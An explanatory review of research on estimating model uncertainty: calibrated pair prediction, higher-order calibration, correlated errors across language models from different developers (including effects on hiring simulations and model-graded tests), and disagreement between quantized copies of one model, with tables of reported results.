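Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between its predicted probability and the true one. At least 95% of the true probabilities then lie within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. If V is 0.0005 for a group of coins that the model gives a 50% chance of heads, at least 95% of them land heads between 40% and 60% of the time.

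For text, the bound uses the ratio C(y) = p(y) / p(y | an expert said y). The probability that y is an answer the experts would never give is at most 1 − C(y). To prove this, let P be the true probability of y for each of the questions that the model can't tell apart. Then C(y) = (mean of P)² / (mean of P²), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can't exceed the share of those questions for which P is above zero.

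A test with the digits of π shows how the ratio works. The researchers trained a small model on true statements about individual digits, in varied wordings. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, C was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and 0.09 for the statement that it is spelled S-E-V-E-N, close to the 1/2 and 1/10 expected for a random digit. Unusual wording has little effect on C because it lowers both probabilities in the ratio. Across many samples, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. But badly formed statements sometimes produced values of C far above 1, which would be impossible if the model were perfectly calibrated.

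The researchers also compared the method with an ensemble of eight networks on images that more than 50 people had each labelled. Each network predicted what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table shows the squared error that each method estimated for its predictions and the actual error, for the better of two versions of pair prediction:

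| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its disagreement didn't change. Its networks were failing in the same way.

Two labels per input give the variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. Suppose that in one bag, half of the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20%. In another, 64% of the coins are fair, 18% always land heads and 18% always land tails. In both bags, the probability of heads has a variance of 0.09, and two tosses of the same coin differ 32% of the time. Telling the bags apart takes four tosses per coin.

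Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels. A model is higher-order calibrated if it outputs a distribution over probabilities that matches how the true probabilities vary among all inputs with the same prediction. For the bag with 64% fair coins, such a model would output 50% with weight 0.64, and 0% and 100% with weight 0.18 each. The same test applies to existing ensembles and Bayesian models. They prove that a model calibrated on k labels per input is higher-order calibrated up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

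The data requirements are severe. For one group of inputs with two possible labels, the paper's bound requires about 2,100 inputs with ten labels each to learn the distribution of ten-label results to within 0.1, with 95% probability. With ten possible labels, it requires nearly 13 million inputs, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger. Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance, but even pairs are rare in pretraining text. An online forum may show several replies to a question, but people who reply later have often read the earlier replies, so their answers aren't independent.

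Ahdritz and colleagues mention that a developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can sample as many answers from the large one as necessary. The small model would then learn how far it is from the large model, which may be wrong. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of answers for fine-tuning, which they think may be easier for large models than changing the architecture. Their guarantee is also relative to the people who supply the answers, so C can be high for a myth that experts often repeat.

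### Asking other developers' models

Users can also get a second opinion by asking models from different developers the same question. These models form an ensemble that other companies have already paid to train, so the user pays only for the extra answers. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, they differ in architecture, training data and post-training. But comparing their answers gives no warning when the models make the same mistake.

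Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. They took all the questions that a given pair of models both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. The averages over all pairs were:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
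| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models made the same mistakes more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. According to the regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is 74%. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

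Suppose, for example, that two models are each right on 80% of questions, and both are wrong on 10%. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 6% of questions and on the right one for 70%. Agreement is still informative, because an answer they agree on is wrong only 8% of the time, compared with 20% for either model alone. But if their wrong choices were random, that error rate would be 4.5%. Disagreements reveal 70% of each model's errors, compared with 83% if wrong choices were random.

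The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same ones more often than chance. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models will tend to agree on an answer that the key wrongly counts as a mistake. This might explain part of the effect of accuracy.

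Adding more models helps less than one would expect from their number. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had firms rank the same applicants with randomly chosen language models and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of this difference is appropriate, because good judges would agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But the models' ratings also deviated from human ratings in similar ways.

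Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model grades another. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so graders in this study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because a grader gives no credit for a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

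### Comparing copies of one model

The way to measure disagreement that takes the least compute is to compare two copies of one model. People who run models on their own computers often store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The rounding changes some answers. *One Model, Two Precisions*, a November 2026 paper from Intel, tests whether these changes reveal mistakes. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and a lower-precision copy of the same weights gave probabilities for the options. The uncertainty score was 1 minus the lower-precision copy's probability for the 8-bit copy's answer. The test used 8,398 multiple-choice questions and two small Qwen3 models.

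The extra copy added almost nothing. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Uncertainty score | 0.6B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after shifting the order of the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

In the smaller model, disagreement between the copies had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, so it added little to what the first copy's probabilities already showed. Adding random noise to the weights was about as informative as rounding them. Rounding more coarsely made the score worse, and a 3-bit copy, which answered almost at random, disagreed with the original most when the original was confident.

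Running the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better. This tests whether an answer survives a change that shouldn't matter, and its correlation with entropy was only 0.47. It also takes more computation than running the 6-bit copy. When the researchers used the scores to decide which questions to pass from the smaller model to the larger one, plain entropy worked better than either form of disagreement for the same total computation.
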